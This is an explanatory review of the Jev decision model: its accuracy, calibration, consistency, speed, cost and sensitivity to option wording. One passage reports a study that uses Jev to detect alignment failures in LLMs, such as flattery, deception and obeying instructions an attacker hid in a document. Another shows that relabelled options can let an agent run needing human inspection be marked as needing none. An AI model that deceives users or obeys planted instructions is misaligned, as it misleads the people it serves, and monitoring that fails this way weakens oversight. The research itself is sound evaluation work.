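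In another pair of tests, adding a step made Jev less accurate. In the first, Jev had to pick the most likely of four labels from how common each one was, and it got all 100 questions right. In the second, it also received a clue that was more likely under some labels than others, so it had to combine two sets of numbers before comparing the options. It got 67 right, while LLMs without reasoning got between 38 and 46 and LLMs with reasoning got between 82 and 100.

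Jev's results on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, seem to contradict this explanation. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev answered 94.3% of questions correctly in subjects that require a lot of calculation and 91.3% in the others. Its score in college physics was 99.0%. Qwen3.8-27B did worse in the calculation subjects, as expected, scoring 74.7% compared with 83.0% in the others. But on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, Jev was weaker in the calculation subjects.

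The researchers suspect that Jev saw MMLU questions during training. They moved every option to a different letter, and Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so it hadn't just memorised the letters. When they hid the question and showed only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev wasn't recognising the right answer from the options alone. It could still have memorised questions together with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, but they haven't done it.

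Duan and colleagues' division problems are the nearest substitute because they were new. Jev scored 44% on them, so memorised answers are a more likely explanation for its MMLU results than skill at arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the division problems had 101 possible answers and MMLU questions have four.

The evidence that answering at once hurts a model is therefore strong for calculation but much weaker for Jev's other shortfalls. GPT-6 Luna came first or second in medicine, finance and law on JEVal without any reasoning, so the lack of written steps can't explain why Jev trailed it there. Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether features of a task, such as the number of options and the length of the text, predicted Jev's gap. They found no significant relationship, but they didn't measure how many steps each task required. A model that knew less about medicine or law would show the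 same gaps.

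## How far Jev's probabilities can be trusted

Jev got about a fifth of JEVal's questions wrong. These mistakes matter less to a company that can tell where they are likely to be. Jev's probabilities are supposed to show this, but TypeSafe has published no measurements of their calibration, as Rafe and Das point out in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026). The evidence on calibration comes from outside researchers.

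### Measuring calibration

Nobody can check calibration from a single answer. If Jev gives "technical" a probability of 0.80 and the ticket is actually about billing, Jev could still be well calibrated, because one in five such answers should be wrong. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen answer, not the rescaled figure that Jev calls confidence.

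The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. For 100 sorted tickets, the calculation might look like this:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
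| 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06, so confidence and accuracy differ by six percentage points on average.

An ECE calculated across several tasks can be low even if Jev is poorly calibrated on each of them. Suppose Jev answers 100 questions about tickets and 100 about contracts, all with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 95 of the ticket questions and 65 of the contract questions right. It is right on 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE on each task alone is 0.15. The legal department would find mistakes in about one in three contract answers, although a confidence of 0.80 implies one in five.

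### Jev's calibration on JEVal

Duan and colleagues calculated the ECE for all 25 configurations in JEVal, using ten confidence groups. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasons first | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SII-Decision-27B | no | 0.0149 |
| Kev-27B | no | 0.0356 |
| Jev | no | 0.0532 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 0.0784 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 0.1005 |
| GPT-6 Luna | no | 0.1159 |
| GPT-6 Sol | no | 0.1309 |
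| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 0.1697 |

Jev was better calibrated than all nine LLM configurations, including GPT-6 Luna, which answered more questions correctly than Jev. Laya, an open decision model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2485, worse than eight of the nine LLM configurations. A model can also be well calibrated and still often be wrong. The smallest version of Kev had a lower ECE than Jev but got half the questions wrong.

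The table shows that Jev's probabilities are more reliable than the ones these LLMs wrote as text. The test didn't use the scores LLMs assign to answer tokens, which may be more reliable than their written probabilities. Jev's lead over GPT-6 Luna nearly disappears on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy (0.287 against 0.297).

### When the true probability is known

Duan and colleagues could calculate the exact probabilities in the two experiments where Jev had to choose the most likely of four hidden labels. When Jev was given only how common each label was, it always chose the most likely one. On average, that label had a true probability of 35.60%, but Jev gave it a probability of 89.35%.

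The probability Jev gave the most likely label was off by an average of 54 percentage points without a clue and 28 with one. Jev had the largest errors of the eight configurations in both experiments. Without the clue, Qwen3.8-27B was off by 3 points when it answered immediately and by 0.1 after reasoning. Jev was the only decision model tested, so the results may not apply to others.

Jev's ECE is low on the rest of JEVal, probably because most of those questions involve a different kind of uncertainty. They have one right answer, and Jev's probability is how sure it is of having found it. With the hidden labels, the numbers made it clear which label was most likely, but not which label a particular case would have. Jev may have been reporting its confidence that it had picked the best option. Its 89% was a little low as a measure of that confidence, but far too high as an estimate of how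 often the label occurs.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities as a forecast. Jev might correctly pick the most popular of four price plans but predict that nine in ten customers will choose it when far fewer would. Tang and Zheng describe a study of simulated population experiments in which using a separate Noul for each option, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, gave much better calibrated results than using a single Choice.

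### Rare events in Texas crash reports

Rafe and Das, at Texas State University, tested Jev on a task where the probabilities were the output they wanted. Police officers in Texas write a short account of each crash, which often mentions details that the official form doesn't cover or that the officer didn't enter on it, such as a driver falling asleep. The researchers had Jev answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts. Sixteen of the questions were Nouls, such as whether the account mentions alcohol or a phone.

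To check the Nouls, three people with graduate training in transport safety read 400 of the accounts without seeing Jev's answers. They judged only what each account stated, not what had probably happened, and every case had at least two judges. The researchers included extra cases where Jev was unsure, because those are the most informative about calibration, then weighted the results to match a random sample of 150,000 accounts. After dropping 49 cases that the readers found unclear or disagreed about, the researchers had 2,416 judgments left.

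Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but the readers found the factor in only 2.7% of cases. A safety office that added up Jev's probabilities to count crashes with that factor would therefore overcount by about 80%. Yet the ECE was only 0.0231, less than half of Jev's figure on JEVal. Most of that error comes from the excess of two percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but large for an event that occurs in fewer than 3% of cases. For rare events, it is therefore worth comparing the average probability with the actual rate as well as looking at the ECE.

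Rafe and Das then corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits two numbers to labelled examples. It works on the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is Jev's probability:

corrected log odds = −0.82 + 1.63 × original log odds

Converting the results back to probabilities gives:

| Jev's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
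| 0.95 | 0.98 |

When Jev gave a factor a 5% chance, the factor was almost never present, and when it gave 90%, the factor was present slightly more than 90% of the time. Jev therefore wasn't overconfident in the usual sense. Most of the excess in its probabilities came from the enormous number of accounts where it gave a low probability that should have been even lower.

A correction looks good on the examples used to fit it, so the researchers fitted it on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 50 different splits. The ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, a factor of 3.3. They also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 factors with enough positive examples. The error fell for ten of them and rose slightly for vehicle defects. The researchers estimate that the labelling took about 3.4 hours per reader, which is little work for a correction that could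 apply to five million accounts.

Part of the excess comes from the way Jev reports its answers. The lowest of its 2.4 million Noul answers on the random sample was 0.01. If no Noul can go below 0.01, Jev's average probability for an event that occurs in 0.2% of accounts will be at least 1%, however well it reads the accounts. Accounts at this minimum contributed 80% of the average for mentions of pregnancy, the rarest factor.

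The researchers used the corrected probabilities to estimate what the official record misses. The coded forms attribute 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use, and the researchers estimated another 1,334 from the accounts. This estimate is fairly believable, because the readers confirmed 90% of the cases where Jev found phone use and the form didn't record it. Recalibration can't fix a question that Jev answers badly, such as whether people wore seat belts. The readers confirmed only 15% of the extra cases Jev found of people not wearing them, so most of those cases are Jev's mistakes.

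Two LLMs judged the same cases and stated a probability for each. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.0027, far better than Jev's, and Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECE of 0.0282, slightly worse than Jev's. Claude was the most accurate of the three, with an F1 of 0.967, compared with 0.908 for Jev and 0.885 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rafe and Das conclude that calibration depends on the individual model, and that choosing a decision model or a more accurate LLM doesn't guarantee good calibration.

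### A low average over 44 benchmarks

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to detect alignment failures, in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers or users don't want. Examples include flattering a user, deceiving them, or obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. The researchers collected 7,193 cases from five small open LLMs, covering 44 benchmarks and ten types of failure. Only some of the cases contained the relevant failure.

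Jev was good at ranking cases. With one general question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886, which means it usually gave a case with the failure a higher probability than a case without it.

Tang and Zheng report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047 for all the cases together but 0.168 on the median benchmark. Small benchmarks exaggerate the ECE because chance alone produces gaps between predicted probabilities and actual results in small groups. Guo and colleagues give 0.074 as the figure for a perfectly calibrated model, and the median was more than twice that. Many of the labels came from other AI models and some were faulty, but the researchers found the same miscalibration on benchmarks with validated labels.

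The researchers trace the error to base rates, meaning how common the failure is in each benchmark. Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and the errors largely cancelled out when the researchers combined the benchmarks, much as they did for the tickets and contracts. This is expected because Jev receives one case at a time, with no information about whether the failure occurs in 5% of the collection or 50%. Jev also lacks this information when a company asks it whether a message is fraudulent, unless the state or the question indicates roughly how common fraud is.

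### Do the answers agree with each other?

Probabilities can also contradict each other, which researchers can detect without knowing the correct answers. If Jev gives a 70% chance that a contract allows early cancellation and a 60% chance that it doesn't, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Calibration tests can miss such contradictions because they usually include only one form of each question.

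Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for them in 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence proves another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical paper supported a yes, a no, or an inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label X, they asked Jev whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They also asked one Choice question with all three labels, making ten questions per item.

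They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and read the scores of its answer tokens. The average errors were:

| What should hold | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three separate labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| The Noul and the Choice agree on X | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev was more consistent than Qwen on all four tests. Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs, while Jev did this once and accepted both in 31 pairs. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as text instead, its error on the first test fell to 0.122, still about twice Jev's. A model can look consistent just by always answering near 0 or 1, so Li and colleagues also compared only the pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities to "X", and the gap was just as large.

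Jev's errors were still about five times as large as its ordinary variation between repeated requests would produce. It tends to give probabilities that are too high when asked about each label separately. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's totals averaged 1.14 and were above 1 for 159 of the 160 items.

For a support desk, this means that the probabilities from separate Nouls for the technical, billing and sales teams will tend to add up to more than 1. The probabilities in a Choice always add up to 1, but TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev's answers to separate questions need not obey such rules. The researchers couldn't make the two formats agree by rescaling the Nouls, so a developer shouldn't mix them in one calculation.

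The inconsistency was largest in borderline cases. When Jev's probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The wording of a question is therefore most likely to change what a program does when the probability is near the middle of the range.

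The size of the problem also varies by task. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Jev's probabilities for a statement and its reverse added up to 1.01 on average. This is very close to the ideal total of 1, although sums above and below 1 can cancel out in an average.

Jev's probabilities on numerical questions can also be checked for consistency. A delivery that takes more than twenty days also takes more than ten, so the probability of more than ten days can't be lower than the probability of more than twenty. Tang and Zheng report an exploratory experiment in which Jev's answers to a series of thresholds broke this rule in 25 of 48 groups. Rounding and ordinary variation could cause small reversals, but a program that uses such answers to estimate a number needs to check for them.

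### Why a correction may not carry over

JevLite uses a correction called temperature scaling, which fits only one number, the temperature. For a yes-or-no question, the correction divides the log odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75 and a temperature of 0.5 turns it into 0.99. With more than two options, it raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers can apply the same correction to the probabilities Jev returns, although a probability shown as 0 will stay 0.

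Temperature scaling can't change a probability of 0.50 on a yes-or-no question, so Rafe and Das needed a second number to lower the crash study's 0.50 to 0.31.

Any such correction assumes that the model will keep making the same kind of error, but Jev's probabilities weren't extreme enough in the crash study and were much too extreme in the hidden-label experiment. Applying the crash study's formula to the hidden labels would raise Jev's average from 89% to about 93%, even further from the true 36%. The formula also reflects how rare the factors were in ordinary crash accounts, so it would give figures that are too low for accounts that police had already picked out for suspected drink-driving.

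Smaller changes also cause problems. Tang and Zheng report that when researchers used Jev to judge other models' answers, the best temperature differed widely between workloads. A temperature fitted on a small sample didn't always help, even on new examples from the same workload.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, used English requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant to choose a confidence level above which at least 95% of Jev's answers would be right. When Brom applied the same level to 51 other languages and regional varieties, accuracy above it reached 95% in only eight. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to push accuracy below the target when the level had been chosen on clean text.

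Recalculating the ECE may not reveal this kind of problem. Brom cites a study of Indonesian regional languages in which Jev's calibration error didn't grow, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Is Jev calibrated?

TypeSafe's claim fairly describes Jev's average behaviour on ordinary questions. Besides JEVal, Brom cites a study of 37 datasets that found Jev well calibrated. Tang and Zheng report that, on Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science labelling tasks, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence of most LLMs, though not than that of the best three.

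A particular customer can rely on the claim much less. Jev was highly confident on the empathy task but did no better than guessing, and in a test of agents that use software tools, its wrong choices had an average confidence of 0.778. On some tasks, even ranking answers by confidence is unreliable. In Brom's tests, the AUROC for telling Jev's and Laya's right answers from their wrong ones ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Tang and Zheng found an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 when Jev graded texts against detailed criteria, and on one set it was no better than chance.

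Good calibration probably does not require a special model. Geuter and colleagues found that the raw probabilities of Gemma 4 31B were very overconfident. Correcting them on yes-or-no questions required a temperature of 7.2, which turns 99% into about 65%. After temperature scaling, Gemma's average ECE on six public datasets was 0.077, against Jev's 0.066. Another unmodified LLM, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than Jev, with 0.052. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, scaling with a single temperature made some cheap LLMs better calibrated than Jev.

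Jev's probabilities are more convenient because a company can use them without labelling any cases first, but a careful customer will still need to label some to check them. Until a company has tested Jev on its own cases, it should take a score of 0.90 to mean "probably more reliable than 0.80", without assuming that nine in ten such answers will be right. If Jev really is right 90% of the time at that score, a sample of 100 such answers will usually contain between 84 and 96 correct ones, so a test of that size can reveal a serious error but not a small one. The company can also use the same labels to fit a temperature to a competing LLM, which removes much of Jev's advantage.

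## Speed and cost

Tang and Zheng's review found that the evidence for Jev is clearest on speed and low cost. How much faster and cheaper Jev is depends heavily on which LLM it replaces and how much text that LLM generates.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

An LLM can read all the tokens of a prompt at once because they are available from the start, but it has to write its reply one token at a time, so a 30-token reply takes about 30 forward passes.

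Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models*, measured the difference by running one open LLM, Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways. The model had to interpret requests for computing jobs, such as reading the text in an image without sending it off the site, by choosing a value for each of several fields. One version read the scores of the allowed values, and the other wrote its choices out as JSON. Both ran on an H100, an Nvidia processor for data centres. These were the median times:

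| Fields | Reading the scores | Writing JSON | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.120 s | 0.764 s | 30 |
| 8 | 0.134 s | 1.519 s | 63 |

The four extra fields added 33 tokens and 0.755 seconds to the written answer, or about 23 milliseconds per token. They hardly affected the version that generated no text.

Long inputs reduce the benefit. When the researchers padded the requests to 16,384 tokens with irrelevant text, reading the scores took 1.16 seconds and writing JSON took 1.55 seconds. Both methods had to read the input first, which took most of the time.

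Output tokens also usually cost about five times as much as input tokens, according to Almeida. They cost six times as much for the OpenAI models listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

### The bill for 400,000 requests

Parikh worked out the cost of 400,000 requests with 250 input tokens each. He assumed that an LLM would write 50 tokens per answer, which makes 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens in total. His LLM was GPT-5 nano, which costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens:

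- Jev: 100 × $0.042 = $4.20
- GPT-5 nano: (100 × $0.05) + (20 × $0.40) = $13.00

Jev's launch price still applied when Parikh published this on 18 October. GPT-5 nano, however, dates from August 2025. The same job on two OpenAI models from the summer of 2026 gives a wider range:

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | free | $4.20 |
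| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after its July price cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at its June launch price | $5 | $30 | $1,100 |

Jev therefore costs about a third as much as one OpenAI model and about 1/260 as much as another. These ratios also go out of date quickly. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, Luna would have cost $220.

Output length affects cost as much as the choice of model does. If GPT-5 nano could answer with a single token, its cost would fall to $5.16, about a dollar more than Jev's. If Luna wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, its cost would rise to about $500.

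For a small job, the price difference may not matter much. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes using Jev to check 9,081 uncertain product matches that human reviewers were never going to get through. The job took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents for about 7.6 million tokens. Reading the same number of tokens with Luna would have cost about $1.52, plus the cost of the output. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of having people check the matches.

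### Faster than what?

TypeSafe gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds and says it can be 40 to 200 times faster than LLMs of similar intelligence. Almeida compares it with frontier models that take 3 to 329 seconds to respond. Times near the top of that range are typical when a model reasons at length, which a developer would rarely have it do to sort a ticket. TypeSafe also ran most of its tests from the West Coast of the United States, where its servers are, so its requests didn't have far to travel.

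Independent researchers mostly report medians between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds for single requests, according to Tang and Zheng, which fits TypeSafe's range. But they found much smaller advantages over LLMs that answer briefly. The first two rows below come from studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, and the others from Li and colleagues:

| Rival | Task | Jev | Rival's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
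| GPT-6 Astra | judging texts | 0.15 s | 1.89 s | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | scientific choices | 0.34 s | 1.39 s | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, no reasoning | four fields as JSON | 0.27 s | 1.77 s | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, minimal reasoning | four fields as JSON | 0.27 s | 0.65 s | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | four fields as JSON | 0.27 s | 0.38 s | 1.4 |

*System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap, with medians of 0.37 seconds for Jev, 0.48 for a DeepSeek model and 0.98 for a Gemini model.

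Cheap LLMs can also be very slow. Tang and Zheng describe a study in which Jev graded texts 30 to 220 times faster than three LLMs from the inexpensive "flash" class. Jev took about 0.2 seconds, so the LLMs must have taken roughly 5 to 44 seconds, presumably because they wrote a lot before giving a grade. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues limited an LLM to one token, it took barely longer than reading the scores from the same weights.

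Jev's response times are also unusually steady, which matters for programs with deadlines. In Li and colleagues' tests, 0.7% of its answers took longer than half a second, compared with 19% of DeepSeek's. In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers had models translate instructions for a mobile phone network, whose fastest suitable control loop allows one second. Jev met that limit on 99.8% of calls, GLM-5.3-Flash on 17.9% and Qwen3.8-Flash on none. The researchers called the models from Sydney, so the trip across the Pacific probably accounts for some of Jev's median time of 0.286 seconds.

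Small differences in speed can have large effects when requests arrive faster than a system can handle them. Li and colleagues simulated a service that could run only four model requests at once and had to finish each within two seconds. At four requests a second, DeepSeek handled 98% correctly and on time, and Jev handled 94%. At 16 a second, Jev still handled at least 91%, but DeepSeek fell to 9% because requests spent too long in the queue. The researchers set the limit of four, though, and a company could often avoid the queue by allowing more simultaneous requests.

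### Many questions in one request

Extra questions add little to Jev's response time. In the contract study that Tang and Zheng cite, 16 extra questions added about 4 milliseconds each, raising the median from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. Both medians are more than twice the half second that TypeSafe gives as its upper limit.

Li and colleagues found an even smaller increase when they put several jobs into one message. Each job had four fields, so eight jobs required 32 answers:

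| Model | One job | Eight jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.27 s | 0.29 s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 s | 0.82 s |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.58 s | 1.56 s |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1.30 s | 3.79 s |

The LLMs slowed down because they had to write out every answer. Jev's accuracy on each job stayed at about 95%.

Adding more fields to each job also left Jev's time at about 0.27 seconds, but the share of jobs with every field correct fell from over 92% with four fields to between 53% and 58% with eight. DeepSeek got at least 90% right with eight fields and took only about 0.2 seconds longer. For most purposes, that is a good reason to use DeepSeek.

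### When the advantage shrinks

A program can cache, or store, a model's answers and reuse one when exactly the same request comes in again. The model then doesn't run, so its speed doesn't matter. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, caching reduced the median time difference between Jev and DeepSeek on the same request to less than a millisecond. In the revised version, it reduced the median time for a whole job to between 0.06 and 0.09 seconds with Jev and with all three hosted LLMs. Their fees fell to less than a cent per 1,000 correctly completed jobs.

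These tests repeated the same eight descriptions, which is ideal for a cache. Support tickets are rarely identical, so a support desk would gain much less. A coding agent that issues the same few commands all day might gain a lot, if the rest of the state also stays the same.

Some LLM providers also give a discount on input they have recently processed. In Parikh's example, this reduces GPT-5 nano's bill from $13 to $8.50. The remaining cost is almost all output, which the discount doesn't cover.

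Other reported gains come mainly from changes to the systems around Jev. Tang and Zheng describe a mobile phone agent that cost 73% less per completed task with Jev. The agent's developers attribute the saving to a new workflow that called an expensive image-reading model less often, and they didn't test how much Jev itself contributed. In a study of future 6G networks, caching and a conventional scheduling program raised the share of jobs completed with Jev from 43% to 96%, while Jev and the competing LLMs differed by only 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points.

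A faster decision may also make no difference to the result. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* tested an image service in which Jev had the lowest median response time but completed 459 of 1,080 requests correctly and on time, compared with 463 for DeepSeek. In the simulated phone network, Li and colleagues found no clear harm to service from the slower models under their standard conditions.

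### Cheaper and dearer than the same rival

Tang and Zheng noticed that two early papers by Li and colleagues seemed to contradict each other on cost. One found Jev about 70% cheaper than DeepSeek, while the other found it 1.7 times as expensive per call. The papers used different workloads, and the group's later tests show how much that can matter. These are the fees per 1,000 correct decisions in the revised version of the first paper:

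| Workload | Jev | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests, four fields | $0.036 | $0.107 |
| The same, padded to 16,384 tokens | $1.04 | $5.46 |
| A choice from 254 services | $0.38 | $0.12 |

Jev was 66% cheaper on the short requests and 81% cheaper on the long ones. But it became more expensive once the list of services to choose from reached 64, and it was three times as expensive with 254.

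The list of services counts as input, so Jev's fee grows with it. DeepSeek also received the list, but its fee for the 254-service test was only about 2% of its fee for the padded requests, compared with 36% for Jev. The company hosting DeepSeek probably gave a discount because the list was the same every time. For a developer with a long, fixed list of options, actual bills are therefore a better comparison than advertised prices.

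### Is the price subsidised?

TypeSafe has just raised $870 million, so it could afford to sell below cost to win customers. Almeida acknowledges in the launch post that the company can't prove its price isn't subsidised. He says it will take time to find out whether the price is sustainable, and he expects it to fall.

Some signs suggest that Jev's price is realistic. TypeSafe reports an operating profit, although it hasn't published accounts. Jev's input price is only 16% below GPT-5 nano's, so much of its price advantage comes from not charging for output, which costs TypeSafe little to produce. But OpenAI might be subsidising its prices, and nobody outside TypeSafe knows how large Jev is or how much computing it needs. A company that plans to build Jev into thousands of places in its software should check that the plan would still make sense at several times the price.

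### Running an open model

A company can avoid TypeSafe's prices by running an open decision model itself. Duan and colleagues report that, on one H100 GPU, their 4-billion-parameter model answers a typical question in about 60 milliseconds and their 27-billion-parameter model in about 110. The larger model is about as accurate as Jev on their benchmark.

Suppose the company rents an H100 for $3 an hour. If the larger model answered 400,000 questions one at a time, it would take about 12 hours and cost $37. The smaller one would cost $20. Both are well above Jev's $4.20, although processing many questions together could be much cheaper. The company also pays for the server while it is idle. A day's rent of $72 would buy about 1.7 billion tokens from TypeSafe, enough for almost seven million requests of 250 tokens. Self-hosting therefore saves money only at very high volumes or when the company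 already has the hardware.

Electricity is a minor part of the cost. Li and colleagues measured 22.5 joules per decision for Qwen3.5-4B on the H100 when reading the scores, compared with 123 joules when writing JSON. At 22.5 joules each, 400,000 decisions use 2.5 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a small electric heater uses in an afternoon.

The time for a single answer can be a poor guide to how many requests a server can handle. In Li and colleagues' service test, the score-reading version couldn't keep up with two decisions a second, although at 0.12 seconds per decision it should manage about eight. AnyJev, which rereads each question with its options in different positions, processed the prompt 57 times per instruction in the phone-network study. At two instructions a second, the slowest 5% waited at least 34.5 seconds in the queue.

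Small models are also much less accurate. On the short requests, the score-reading Qwen model got every field right 64% of the time, compared with 94% for Jev. Laya answered in 0.055 seconds but got only 11% completely right.

For a task that rarely changes, a conventional classifier may be a better choice. In *Decision-Modelle*, a German guide, Cornelißen (2026) notes that a well-trained one can be cheaper and more accurate, but knows of no neutral comparison on the same data. In Li and colleagues' tests, small classifiers answered in 3 to 4 milliseconds. But when the researchers replaced a quarter of the list of services, a classifier retrained on 76 examples correctly identified only 15% of requests for the new services, while Jev identified all of them. An older kind of model that compares the meaning of a request with each service's description got 94% right in 3 milliseconds, without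 retraining. It was poor at recognising requests that no service could handle, but for a simple matching task it could cost far less to run than Jev or an LLM.

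## How wording, context and hidden bias change the answers

Jev can give different answers to two requests that mean the same thing to a person. Renaming an option, choosing another question type or reordering a list can change the result. Jev's replies don't include reasons, so the effect is easy to miss.

### When an option's name contradicts its definition

Each option in a Choice has a name and a definition. Sun and colleagues tested which of the two a model follows by swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no". They used 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the work of AI agents. For the question of whether a person should review an agent's work, the options were:

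| Name | Original definition | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| yes | A human should inspect this run | No human attention is warranted |
| no | No human attention is warranted | A human should inspect this run |

If a run needs inspection, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". A model that relies on the usual meaning of the words still answers "yes", which now means that nobody inspects the run.

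The researchers measured AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections), where guessing gives 0.5. Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 before the swap to 0.581 after it. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one run that needs inspection and one that doesn't, Jev would rank about 815 correctly before the swap and 581 after it. Every answer was still one of the two permitted options.

They also counted flips, the cases where a model chose a different definition after the swap:

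| Names | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| false/true | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| negative/positive | 4.2% | 48.3% | 23.4% |
| 0/1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A/B | 1.7% | 6.0% | 26.0% |

Neutral names had almost no effect on Jev beyond its ordinary variation between repeated requests. Random strings such as "xg6a6" did no more harm than 0 and 1. Laya's AUC with "yes" and "no" fell to 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it mostly ranked the cases backwards, which moving the threshold can't fix.

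Sun and colleagues tentatively attribute Open-Jev's lower rate on "yes" and "no" to its averaging readout. But Open-Jev was only about 60% accurate before the swap, and it may partly have favoured one definition regardless of the case. It also flipped more often with A and B than with "yes" and "no", so the meaning of the names can't fully explain its results.

### Accurate names can do harm too

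*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tests whether option names can lower open models' accuracy even when they match their definitions, as they normally would in practice. The researchers wrote 3,500 support-ticket questions with two options, "escalate" and "hold". The definitions contained the company's rule, for example to escalate a ticket if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund. One version of Laya got 74.2% of the questions right with these names and 89.3% when the options were renamed A and B. Presumably "escalate" brings in a general idea of which tickets are serious, and this competes with the company's rule.

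The researchers traced the effect to one line of code that puts each option's name before its definition in Laya's input. Von, another open model, receives only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, renaming the options no longer changed anything. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to Von's input, its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. They didn't test Jev, but option names must reach its model in some form, since changing them changes its answers.

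Neutral names can also make answers worse. On the ordinary tasks, where a name like "positive" describes the class well, removing the names lowered Laya's score by about four percentage points. In a test by Sun and colleagues with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. A developer can check a particular question by sending it twice, with different names but the same definitions. This needs no labelled answers, and a large difference between the two results means the names are affecting the decision.

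A confidence threshold is a poor substitute for this check. When names contradicted definitions, Laya's wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones, so a system that escalated only low-confidence answers would have tended to accept the wrong ones.

Azizi and colleagues found that adding "Is it false that" to the front of a question hardly changed the open models' probabilities, so most of their right answers became wrong. Jev does better with a plain "not". In the consistency test described earlier, its probabilities for a statement and its negation nearly added up to 1. TypeSafe warns about double negatives, though, so positive wording is still safer.

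### Changing the question type or the list of options

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. They asked Jev for the same judgments as a Choice and as a Score, with the same descriptions of the levels. On one set of chatbot replies, accuracy was 56.2% with Choice and 66.7% with Score. Score did significantly better on four of the seven sets with graded levels and significantly worse on none.

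Some of that gain may come from arithmetic. Suppose Jev gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. A Choice picks level 0, the most probable. The expected level is 0.95, which the researchers rounded to 1. That middle grade is often closer to the average a group of human raters would give. The Choice version also had an extra option for texts that Jev couldn't assess.

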